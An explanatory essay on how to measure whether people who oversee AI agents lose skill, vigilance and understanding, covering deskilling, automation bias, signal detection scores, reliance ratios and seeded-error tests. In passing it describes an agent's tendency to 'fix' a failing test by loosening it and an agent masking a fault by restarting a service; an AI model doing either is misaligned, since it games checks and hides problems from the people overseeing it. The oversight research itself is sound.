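# Measuring the loss of human understanding of AI systems that people depend on

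## Complacency, deskilling and loss of comprehension

People now delegate a lot of work to AI systems while remaining responsible for it, such as writing and running software, reading medical images and drafting contracts. Loss of human understanding here means that these people become less able to judge, repair or take over what the system does. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, raised this concern decades ago about autopilots and automatic control rooms, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. The loss is hard to measure because a person's results stay good as long as the system works well. Heavy use is also weak evidence of the loss, since someone who relies on a system all day may still understand it well.

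Imagine an engineer who is responsible for an online shop's refund service and wrote most of it. For the past year, agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, using tools such as a code editor) have written and deployed the changes and dealt with routine alarms, while she approves what they propose. One night the service starts paying some customers twice. She had approved the faulty change a week earlier, in under a minute, after seeing that the tests passed. Now she has to trace the fault through the logs by hand. She used to do this well, but she has become slow and unsure. She also doesn't know that in the spring an agent added a queue that resends any refund request left unanswered for ten seconds.

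She may have lost the habit of checking, the skill of doing the work and the knowledge of how the service works, and she could have lost any one of these without the others.

### What the engineer may have lost

Her one-minute approval was complacency if she checked less than was warranted by the agent's reliability and the harm an error could do. The definition needs that condition because checking takes time and attention. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites an experiment in which computer help made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to his workload. An engineer can reasonably approve a new button colour with little checking, but a change to payments warrants more. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the empirical studies and finds complacency when people had several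 tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention. Agents that keep asking for permission add to those demands. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who approve one prompt after another stop examining them closely.

Her slowness with the logs is deskilling, the decline of a person's skill at a task after automation takes it over. The word also has an older meaning, a reduction in the skill a job requires, and the two are still confused. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues) traces the older meaning to Harry Braverman's 1974 account of work broken up into standardized tasks that need less expertise. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) uses both meanings in consecutive sentences, defining deskilling first as a drop in the skill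 that a task requires and then as the erosion of clinicians' own reasoning. A job can shrink to pressing "approve" years before the person in it loses the ability to do the old one. The job description won't show whether she still has that ability, so someone has to look at her unaided performance, meaning how well she does the task without the AI.

Not knowing about the queue is a loss of comprehension, which means understanding a system well enough to predict and explain what it does, find its faults and intervene. Comprehension depends on a mental model, her internal picture of how the service works and what it will do next. In *Position*, a paper that proposes a minimum level of understanding for human oversight, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that comprehension is separate from vigilance and manual skill. A watchful person may notice a fault at once but be unable to regain control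 because she cannot work out which assumption failed. A software developer can forget a language's syntax and still know what oversight requires, which is the design's purpose, the ways it can fail and its invariants (conditions that must always hold, such as one payment per refund).

Lin and colleagues observe that people tend to prescribe monitoring and alerts when they diagnose complacency, and periodic manual practice when they diagnose deskilling. The engineer would not have learned about the queue from either remedy.

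Reliance and trust are distinct from these losses. Reliance is acting on an AI system's output, whether or not one could have judged that output. Trust is the expectation that the system will do well, and a person short of time may rely on a system she distrusts. Reliance can also change while understanding stays the same. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that operators let the computer carry most of the responsibility for assigning tasks when the load was light, and overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. They presumably understood the computer equally well in both cases.

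Automation bias is following an automated system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. It shows only in particular decisions where the system has failed, whereas complacency can have no bad consequences for months while the agent happens to be right. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, instead classify following incorrect advice as automation bias and missing a problem the system did not flag as complacency. An experiment that counts unnoticed faults might therefore report either one, depending on whose definitions it uses, so what the participants did is a safer guide than the label.

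### Loss needs a baseline

Suppose the engineer has a junior colleague, hired after the agents arrived, who traces the double refunds as slowly as she does. Her skill has declined, but he never acquired it because AI did the work through which he would have learned. His case is called never-skilling. A single test can't distinguish it from deskilling, because both people get the same score. To show deskilling, a researcher needs an earlier measurement of the same person, or at least a convincing comparison with similar people who kept doing the work by hand.

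The terms come largely from medicine. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) lists deskilling, never-skilling and "mis-skilling", in which errors or bias in the AI's output reinforce incorrect behaviour. *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, 2025) uses the same three terms, while Natali and colleagues call never-skilling "upskilling inhibition". Measures of confidence or speed can miss mis-skilling, because a person may perform the incorrect behaviour fluently.

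In 2026, JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, reported a group of researchers' proposal that never-skilling could come about in three ways. The AI may supply the answer, so that the student never develops the reasoning. Students may fail to learn when to trust an output and when to verify it. Or they may stop monitoring their own thinking and no longer recognize when they are uncertain. This is a model of what could happen, and Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, uses the conditional, saying that never-skilling "would happen" during formative training.

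*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) points out that a doctor with long general experience may still meet a condition for which she has only a weak mental template, or none, and with that condition she is a beginner. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar case in software, where an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in a programming language new to her. The baseline is therefore specific to a particular skill, and years in the profession are a poor proxy for it.

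Loss of understanding is also difficult to measure in software because the software keeps changing. An engineer might understand a refund service in January, but by September agents may have rewritten much of it. She may still remember all of the January version and be unable to predict what the service will do. Her understanding of the service has then fallen because she never understood the new parts. Anyone measuring this loss has to specify which version the questions are about.

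Nobody has ever understood some aspects of how AI agents work. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind most current agents, produces its answers through calculations over billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually. Abdulnour and colleagues describe such models as unpredictable black boxes whose low transparency limits any assessment of their reliability. Mitchell and colleagues say that questions about why an agent picked one tool over another, or changed its plan halfway, can be effectively unanswerable. The agent's own written reasoning does not settle them, since it may not reflect what drove the action. An engineer cannot lose an explanation that no one had, so if a test requires one, she will fail however little she has delegated.

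### What is understood, and by whom

Those examples mix up several objects of understanding. One is the task, such as what counts as a correct refund or how to find a fault. Another is the AI's behaviour, such as this agent's tendency to "fix" a failing test by loosening it. A third is the code and infrastructure that the agent produces and runs. The engineer may understand the task well and have a good sense of how the agent behaves, but understand almost nothing of the code and infrastructure. Training in how to use AI tools improves understanding of the AI's behaviour at best, and Lin and colleagues criticise such training for not improving reasoning within the domain.

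Mitchell and colleagues cite a finding by Dhanorkar and colleagues that developers become "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and then struggle to find and fix even simple issues. This finding describes a loss of comprehension and does not show that those developers can no longer program.

It also matters who understands the system. A team can cope with one member's ignorance if another member has the missing knowledge and can be reached. But an organisation can lose comprehension without anyone forgetting anything, if the only person who knew resigns. Natali and colleagues warn that organisations may grow fragile as they forget how to operate without AI. Janet Rafner, a management researcher at Aarhus University, makes the same distinction between individual expertise and organisational capacity in *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM. Adding up individual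 test scores would not measure that organisational capacity. In an example from Bainbridge, an operator only has to watch the automatic system and call the supervisor, but the supervisor is out of practice too.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page journal paper on process industries, such as chemical and power plants, with examples from the cockpit. Bainbridge reasons from other people's studies and from how plants work, and reports no experiment of her own.

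Designers regard human operators as unreliable and inefficient, and try to remove them from the system. They automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. These remaining tasks are mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects, and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. When the process swings, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last adjustment. He also takes over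 when something unusual is happening, and so needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Operators also need two kinds of knowledge. The first is long-term knowledge of the plant, which they develop only through use and feedback and can recall quickly only if they use it often. People mostly don't retain classroom teaching without practice. The second is knowledge of the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information.

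People are also poor at monitoring automated systems. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace this watching, but then someone must notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that the computer was installed because it decides better and faster than the operator, who is then asked to confirm that it decides well. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

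She writes that there was some concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. This matters for measurement because the staff of such a plant could pass every test this year, and the people hired to replace them as they retire could fail the same tests in fifteen years, even though no individual's skills had declined.

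*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three technology-dependent domains to identify where the ironies persisted, and Mitchell and colleagues think that emerging evidence extends them to AI agents. Bainbridge's argument fits AI agents closely, but not in every respect. It relies heavily on time pressure, and she concedes that people without it can be impressive problem solvers. In ordinary code review, an engineer has more time than a plant operator managing a chemical reaction, provided she uses it and the agents don't produce code faster than she can read it. She loses that advantage during an outage. She is also worse off than the operator in one respect, because no fully specified rules exist for most of what an agent decides. Bainbridge's computers followed such rules, so an operator with enough time could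 in principle have checked a decision against them.

### Why good results hide the decline

A company usually records the joint result of person and system, which shows little about the person's contribution. Suppose an agent gets 98 of every 100 changes right and an engineer catches half of the bad ones, so that 99 in 100 of the changes released are correct. If she stops catching errors, the figure drops to 98, which a manager could attribute to a bad month. If the company also switches that month to an agent that gets 99.2 in 100 right, the joint figure rises even though she no longer contributes anything.

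These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Let *p* be the share of changes that the agent gets right and *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and repairs. If she never rejects a good change, the joint success rate is *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*. Her contribution is the second term, which shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches one, regardless of her skill. The joint rate also counts a misspelt label and a double payment as one error each, so it understates how much her attention mattered.

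Lin and colleagues describe the same masking without the algebra. AI assistance substitutes for the missing understanding, so tests pass, dashboards look plausible, and day-to-day decisions go through. That understanding is needed only when an anomaly occurs and someone has to say which assumption failed and which evidence contradicts the AI's recommendation. Lin and colleagues argue that a more accurate AI doesn't remove the difficulty, because rarer failures also give people fewer chances to learn.

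Automation can also hide the fault itself. Bainbridge points out that an automatic controller "camouflages" a developing failure by compensating for it, so the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control. An agent that restarts a crashing service every few hours would hide the fault from the engineer in the same way. According to slides on automation failure hosted by NASA, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it performs correctly and greater problems when it fails. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

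Lin and colleagues go further and argue that oversight collapses abruptly once understanding falls below a threshold. That may be right, but their curve illustrates the idea rather than plotting measurements. A steady decline would feel just as sudden to the people involved if nobody looked at it until the first serious outage.

Jacob Sherson, who directs the Center for Hybrid Intelligence at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". He is probably right if we measure only how people perform with AI. But an employer can look for deskilling sooner by taking the AI away for a day and seeing how people do. The same article mentions a study that gave an earlier look at deskilling through doctors' results without AI.

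## Why reliance and understanding are hard to tell apart

Few employers will take the AI away often, so most of what they know about a reviewer comes from records of her work with it, which show how many outputs she accepted, how many she changed and how long she took. These records measure reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that reliance is directly observable because it is behaviour. Understanding can't be observed directly, and two people who behave identically can differ greatly in how much they understand.

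Suppose the engineer from the refund service also looks after a currency converter. She designed it, knows the ways it can fail and wrote an automatic test for each of them, so she accepts almost every change the agent proposes to it. She relies heavily on the agent and understands the converter well. A finance manager at the same company refuses to let the agent touch invoices and has a clerk do them by hand. He hardly relies on the agent, and he has no idea what it would do with an invoice. Anyone who read only the acceptance log would worry about the engineer and not the manager.

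*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which also lists understanding and over-reliance separately. Under one item, people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to understand its capacities and limitations. Under a separate item, they should stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. An overseer could meet either requirement without meeting the other.

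### Checking an output and recognising an error

A reviewer stops an error only if she looks at the output properly and also sees that it is wrong. A small model, invented here for illustration, keeps these apart. Let *q* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *k* the share of outputs she properly checks, and *u* the share of wrong outputs she recognises among those she checks. The errors that slip through then make up this share of all outputs:

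*q*(1 − *ku*)

Suppose 5% of a system's outputs are wrong. One reviewer checks 90% of outputs but recognises only 40% of the errors she looks at. Another checks 40% and recognises 90%. Both catch 36% of the errors and miss the rest, which make up 3.2% of all outputs. Their records look the same, but the first reviewer needs to learn the system, while the second needs more time or a reason to check more outputs.

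If their employer makes both of them check everything, the diligent reviewer lets 3.0% through, hardly better than before, while the knowledgeable one lets 0.5% through. Dividing each reviewer's ordinary catch rate by her catch rate under a full check also gives *k*, which is 36/40 = 0.9 for the diligent reviewer and 36/90 = 0.4 for the knowledgeable one. This only works if the checks a reviewer is ordered to make resemble the ones she would make by choice.

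The model also assumes that a reviewer's choice of what to check is unrelated to which outputs are wrong, but good reviewers check where they expect errors. Suppose the knowledgeable reviewer still checks 40% of outputs, but her knowledge of the service lets her cover 80% of the wrong ones. Then only 1.4% of all outputs are errors that slip through. Her *k* for wrong outputs now partly measures understanding, because she had to know where errors were likely. A low rate of checking is therefore weak evidence of complacency unless someone also knows what she skipped.

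### Telling wrong from right, and being ready to reject

Another weakness of counting caught errors is that a reviewer who rejects everything catches them all. Evaluators also need to count the correct outputs she rejects. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people distinguish a signal from noise, uses both counts. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it as a way to think about human oversight.

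In the theory, every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, and she rejects any output that arouses more than a certain threshold. Wrong outputs tend to arouse more suspicion than right ones, but both vary, so they are represented by two overlapping bell curves. Her sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It is zero if wrong outputs look no more suspicious to her than right ones. Her readiness to reject depends on where she sets the threshold, which she can move without changing her sensitivity.

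If *H* is the share of wrong outputs she rejects and *F* the share of right outputs she rejects, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The threshold, which the literature calls the criterion, is −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. A lower value means that she rejects more readily. Here are three invented reviewers who each see 2,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong.

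| Reviewer | Rejects, of wrong outputs | Rejects, of right outputs | *d′* | Criterion | Errors caught | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.70 | 60 | 95 |
| B | 90% | 27% | 1.9 | −0.33 | 90 | 513 |
| C | 60% | 27% | 0.87 | 0.18 | 60 | 513 |

A and B are equally good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, but B is more willing to reject outputs. C catches as many errors as A only by rejecting more than five times as many correct outputs. A company that counted caught errors would put B first and rate A and C the same. Counting correct decisions is no better, because someone who accepted all 2,000 outputs unread would be right 95% of the time, compared with 93% for A.

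Whether B is too suspicious or A too trusting depends on the best threshold, which in turn depends on how common errors are and on the benefit or harm of each outcome, as an appendix to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. Compared with A, B catches 30 more errors and rejects 418 more right outputs. B's threshold is therefore better only if a missed error does at least 14 times as much harm as a needless rejection, which is plausible for a double payment but not for a misspelt label. If the agent improved until one output in a thousand was wrong, that ratio would have to be above 700. People who reject less as an AI gets better may be adjusting sensibly, so a falling rejection rate doesn't show that they have lost any ability.

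The threshold can change without a significant change in sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked without AI, some received AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI but got no recommendation. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than people without AI, but the type of help made no significant difference to sensitivity. Knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity and had no effect on the threshold. However, the signal people had to detect was a theme in the words, so the experiment measured how well they did the task. They might be better or worse at spotting the AI's errors.

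Scores that ignore wrongly rejected work can make a reviewer look much better than it is. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. They varied how much detail the recommender gave about its own checking. The reviewers caught between 99.3% and 100% of the errors at every level of detail. But the most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations when there was no account of the checking and 96% when the account was most detailed. Because the reviewers were language models, the result is relevant to the scoring method but provides little evidence about human reviewers.

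### Lapses and inability

Reviewer A's *d′* of 1.9 could still have more than one explanation. She may have moderate skill and look carefully at every output, or she may be highly skilled but often accept outputs without looking. Suppose that when she looks, she rejects 95% of wrong outputs and 8% of right ones, which is a *d′* of about 3. If she accepts 37% of outputs unread, her overall rejection rates are 60% and 5%, which match A's figures. So *d′* removes the general readiness to reject from the score but does not separate *k* from *u*.

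*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task, says that deficits in attention, motivation or training may each impair detection. More practice might help with a lack of training, but it won't do much for someone who has stopped watching the AI.

Researchers who measure eyesight and hearing have the same problem. They infer perceptual ability from people's responses, which assumes that nothing else determined those responses. *Sit still and pay attention*, a study of children's lapses in concentration during such tests, calls that assumption "seldom correct". One remedy is to add a separate term for lapses to the model. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* assumes that observers lapse on 2% of trials, through inattention or a wrong key press. Another remedy is to include catch trials, which are so easy that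 almost any failure must be a lapse, as *Psychophysics with children* does.

The equivalent for the engineer would be a proposed change that deletes the whole refund service. If she approves it, she almost certainly didn't look. Less extreme items are harder to interpret, because someone who doesn't know the system may miss an error that seems obvious to the person who planted it. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* warns that mistakes on the easiest items can also come from low sensitivity, and doesn't treat those mistakes alone as evidence of lapses. A fixed lapse rate of 2% would also be a poor guess for someone approving her fortieth change of the afternoon.

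Sometimes a reviewer scores poorly because of the task. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic AI errors, which a person can learn to identify, from random errors, which follow no pattern. Nobody can pick out the random errors, so a low score on them doesn't show that the reviewer understands too little.

### Whether people follow the right advice

Other measures test for appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it isn't enough to count how often a person ends up agreeing with right advice and disagreeing with wrong advice, because she may already have reached the same answer before seeing the advice. They therefore ask for her answer both before and after the advice, and compute two ratios from these answers.

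Suppose the engineer and an agent both judge whether 100 refund claims are valid. She writes down her answer, sees the agent's, and then gives a final answer. We exclude the 70 claims on which her first answer matches the agent's, because we can't tell whom she relied on. Of the other 30, the agent is right on 20 and her first answer is right on 10.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which she switches to the AI's answer when she was wrong and the AI is right. She does so for 12 of the 20 claims, so her RAIR is 60%.
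- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which she keeps her answer when she was right and the AI is wrong. She does so for 7 of the 10 claims, so her RSR is 70%.

The two ratios have to be read together, because a person who always accepts the AI's advice has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and a person who never accepts it has the reverse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that showed which features mattered, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. People would produce the same pattern if they became more willing to accept the advice but no better at judging it.

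The ratios fit into signal detection theory if following right advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice counts as a false alarm. The hit rate is then RAIR and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. When the AI's advice came without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%, so people followed right advice 29.6% of the time and wrong advice 28.1% of the time. They mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR to indicate that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but people who mostly keep their first answer will have a high RSR even if they can't recognise wrong advice.

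When the AI highlighted the words behind its advice, RAIR rose to 38.9%, a borderline significant change, and RSR fell to 69.5%. This looks like a small gain in people's ability to tell good advice from bad. The AI was 86% accurate on such reviews in general, but half of its advice in the experiment was wrong, so people may respond differently in ordinary use.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a similar reluctance across ten datasets, which included skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They could tell right advice from wrong, but not well.

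Some studies combine all responses to advice into one score, which can rise even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If most of the advice is right, people who follow it more often score higher, even if they choose at random which advice to follow. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against reading the gain as a better ability to tell the two apart.

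Labels for the same behavior also vary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, lists three ways of classifying the outcomes. A person who starts with a wrong answer and switches to right advice shows "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. The review finds limited research on whether these measures are valid and on whether there is consensus about them.

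### Relying too much, or in the wrong places

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to counting every AI error a person accepts as over-reliance. A person can accept the AI's answers exactly as often as she should and still accept the wrong ones. Their framework separates how often she relies on the AI from how well she chooses when to rely on it.

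They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person accepts the AI's answer when it differs from her own. The engineer switched to the agent's answer on 15 of the 30 disputed claims (12 rightly and 3 wrongly), so her level is 50%. If the evidence in front of her was enough to settle every claim, an ideal decision-maker would have switched on only the 20 claims where the agent was right, a level of 67%, and got all 30 right. The engineer got 19 right.

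An ideal decision-maker who could switch only 15 times, like the engineer, would use all 15 switches on claims where the agent was right and keep the 10 where his own answer was right, getting 25 right. The drop from 30 to 25 is the reliance loss, which comes from switching too rarely. The drop from 25 to 19 is the discrimination loss, which comes from switching on the wrong claims. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by what an ideal chooser gains over always following the better of the two parties. That gain is 10 claims here, so the losses are 0.5 and 0.6.

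Encouraging the engineer to trust the agent more would address only the reliance loss. She would have done slightly better by following the agent on all 30 claims, because it was right about 20 of them.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that people over-relied on the AI when it gave explanations. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from seeing the human answers.

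Discrimination loss is a closer measure of a lack of understanding than an acceptance rate is. It compares people's performance with the best use of the information they had, so in principle it excludes errors that nobody could have recognised. In practice, researchers have to estimate that best use. Guo and colleagues mainly used an approximation that treats each observed outcome as if it had been predictable. This overstates what was possible, but they report that a more conservative approximation supported the same conclusions. Neither version can distinguish someone who read the evidence and misunderstood it from someone who didn't read it.

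### What an unaided first answer changes

Both Schemmer and colleagues and Guo and colleagues need to know what a person would have answered alone, because a final answer that matches the AI's could come from relying on the AI or from the person's own judgment. The answers people give before seeing the AI's also measure their unaided performance on the cases they are reviewing.

But asking for a first answer changes the work. The engineer normally sees the agent's proposal first and may never form her own opinion. An experiment that makes her commit to one interrupts the habit it is meant to observe, and may also make her more attached to her answer. How much this matters depends on the task. Guo and colleagues report that an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, found no clear difference in accuracy between those who saw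 the AI's prediction immediately and those who answered first. Those participants answered a yes-or-no question about a short profile, whereas the engineer would have to write a 400-line code change herself to give a first answer. An easier substitute might be to have her note, before she opens the change, which parts of the service it should touch and what could go wrong.

The ratios can also mislead when someone's skill is falling, because each counts only the cases she first got wrong or only those she first got right. Suppose that last year the engineer was wrong on her own about 10 of 100 claims, all of them hard, and switched to the agent's right answer on 4. Her RAIR was 40%. This year she is also wrong about 20 easy claims. She recognises the agent's right answer on 18 of those and switches to it, and she again switches on 4 of the hard ones. Her RAIR has risen to 22 out of 30, or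 73%, because she got worse at the job. Anyone who tracks these ratios over time should also report the accuracy of the first answers.

### People choose how much to rely

Suppose a company finds that the engineers who use agents most do worst on a test about the codebase. The agents may have weakened their understanding, but the scores would look the same if engineers who never understood the codebase well used agents more because they needed the help. The opposite bias is also possible, because experts who know which jobs are safe to delegate may delegate more than their colleagues and still do well on the test. Their scores would then hide a real loss of understanding among other engineers.

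In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI also followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425). People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported less reliance, and people who used the AI's explanations reported more. The correlation between using evidence and reporting less reliance could mean that reading the evidence made people wary, or that wary people were more likely to read it.

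Berger and colleagues give some reason to doubt the simplest version of this worry. In the five datasets where the same people had worked with and without AI, the researchers sorted participants by their accuracy without it. The strongest and weakest performers didn't differ systematically in how well they told right advice from wrong or in how readily they followed advice. However, the experimenters gave participants advice on every case. At work, people also decide whether to consult the AI, and weaker performers may consult it more often.

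Testing the same person repeatedly removes the effect of fixed differences between people. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a "drift rate", the change in unaided performance between two tests divided by the time between them. They measure dependence separately, as the AI's performance alone divided by the joint performance. They have tried both measures only in a simulation. The drift rate measures deskilling directly, but the dependence ratio has the masking problem described earlier. In that example, the figures were 98% for the agent alone and 99% with the engineer. The ratio is therefore 0.99, in the band that Di Santi and Florida label "AI-dominated", and it would be almost the same if she caught nothing.

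Repeated tests also don't establish the cause. An engineer who becomes a manager has less time to code, so she both delegates more to the AI and gets out of practice. Randomly assigning who uses the AI solves this, but few employers will do that with their staff for the years in which deskilling might develop.

### Rare errors and planted ones

All of these measures need enough wrong outputs. Suppose 2% of an agent's changes are wrong and the engineer reviews 20 changes a day. After 50 working days, she has reviewed about 20 wrong changes. If she caught 12 of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Estimating it to within ten percentage points would require about 92 errors, which would take most of a working year. By then the agent and the service would both have changed. Somebody would also have to find the errors she missed to know how many there were.

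Seeded errors avoid this problem. They are mistakes deliberately put into the AI's output to see whether reviewers catch them. The experimenter knows how many there are, can plant as many as she needs, and can choose which piece of knowledge each one tests. For example, an error that breaks the rule of one payment per refund tests something different from a typing mistake. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a similar test as a way to check compliance with the AI Act. Overseers monitor a system for a set period, and testers see whether the overseers detect the bad outputs and step in. A checklist takes fewer resources, but it may record only that someone received training, not whether they catch errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that the tests demand a lot of expertise and may not carry over from one workplace to another, so they suggest combining tests with checklists.

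A reviewer might reject a seeded error for a bad reason, so it helps to ask the reviewer what is wrong with it. Chen and colleagues did this with their language models and found that in 98% of catches, the model named the requirement that the recommendation had broken. With people, the same question would distinguish someone who recognised the fault from someone who was only suspicious.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to see than real ones. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always on the screen, and they say that their results don't extend to concealed errors. An agent's worst mistakes may well be plausible ones that no tester would think of. A difference in difficulty would skew any estimate of real errors based on planted ones. Suppose a team catches 60% of its planted errors and finds 12 real ones in the same month. If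 both kinds are equally hard to catch, there were 20 real errors and the team missed 8. If the team catches only 30% of real errors, there were 40 and it missed 28.

Planting errors also makes errors more common. If reviewers meet a mistake in every fifth output instead of every fiftieth, they have good reason to check more, and the test then measures their vigilance under unusual conditions. A tester can keep the rate low, but then the test takes as long as waiting for real errors. Reviewers who notice one planted error may start hunting for others, or may recognise them by some quirk of style. In either case, *k* rises for as long as they believe they are being tested. I expect the test to distort *u* less, because knowing about the test doesn't teach anyone how the refund queue works. A surprise test would be better for measuring how often reviewers check, though an announced one is good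 enough for measuring recognition.

The designs in this table answer different questions, so a study of lost understanding would usually need several of them.

| Design | What it isolates | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Log how often people accept the AI's output | Level of acceptance | Reliance, agreement, understanding and the AI's own accuracy |
| Seed errors in ordinary work and count catches | Share of errors caught, *ku* | Checking, recognition and readiness to reject |
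| Count rejections of both wrong and right outputs | Sensitivity, apart from readiness to reject | Lapses of attention and inability |
| Make people check every output and name the fault | Recognition, *u* | Knowledge of the task and knowledge of this system; everyday checking remains unknown |
| Compare ordinary checking with a full check | Checking, *k*, for wrong outputs | Diligence and skill at choosing what to check |
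| Add very easy catch items | Lapses of attention | Lapses and very low skill, if the items aren't easy enough |
| Ask for an answer before and after advice (RAIR and RSR) | Response to right and wrong advice; unaided accuracy | Changes in discrimination and changes in which cases count |
| Compare choices with an ideal decision-maker | Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Unread evidence and misunderstood evidence |
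| Repeat tests without the AI | Change in unaided performance | Effects of the AI and of other changes at work |
| Assign AI use at random and test later without it | Effect of AI use on unaided performance | Lost skill and lost knowledge of the system, unless the test covers each |

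## What people say they understand and what tests show

Most of those designs need a simulation, planted errors or time away from normal work, so it is easier to ask people about their own thinking. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, used an online panel to survey 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three times they had used AI for work and said whether they had done any critical thinking each time. They reported doing so in 59% of the 936 usable examples. They also rated how much effort six mental activities had taken compared with working without AI, from "much less effort" to "much more effort".

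Most ratings fell on the "less effort" side, from 55% for evaluation to 79% for comprehension. "Comprehension" is a term from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals, and covers organising, summarising and translating ideas. A worker who has ChatGPT summarise a report spends less effort on comprehension in that sense, but she may understand the report better or worse than before.

Lee and colleagues give four possible explanations for a fall in effort. People may do the same thinking with the AI's support, hand the thinking over to the AI, think less, or mistake less effort in general for less critical thinking. The researchers noticed this mistake among their respondents, often when people were satisfied with the AI's answer.

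The survey also found that for each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, the odds that a person reported thinking critically about a task were about half as high, after adjusting for other factors. For each extra point of confidence in their own ability, the odds were about 30% higher. The first result could reflect complacency, but people also have less reason to scrutinise a tool on tasks it does well, and nobody tested whether their confidence was justified. Lee and colleagues don't claim to have shown a cause.

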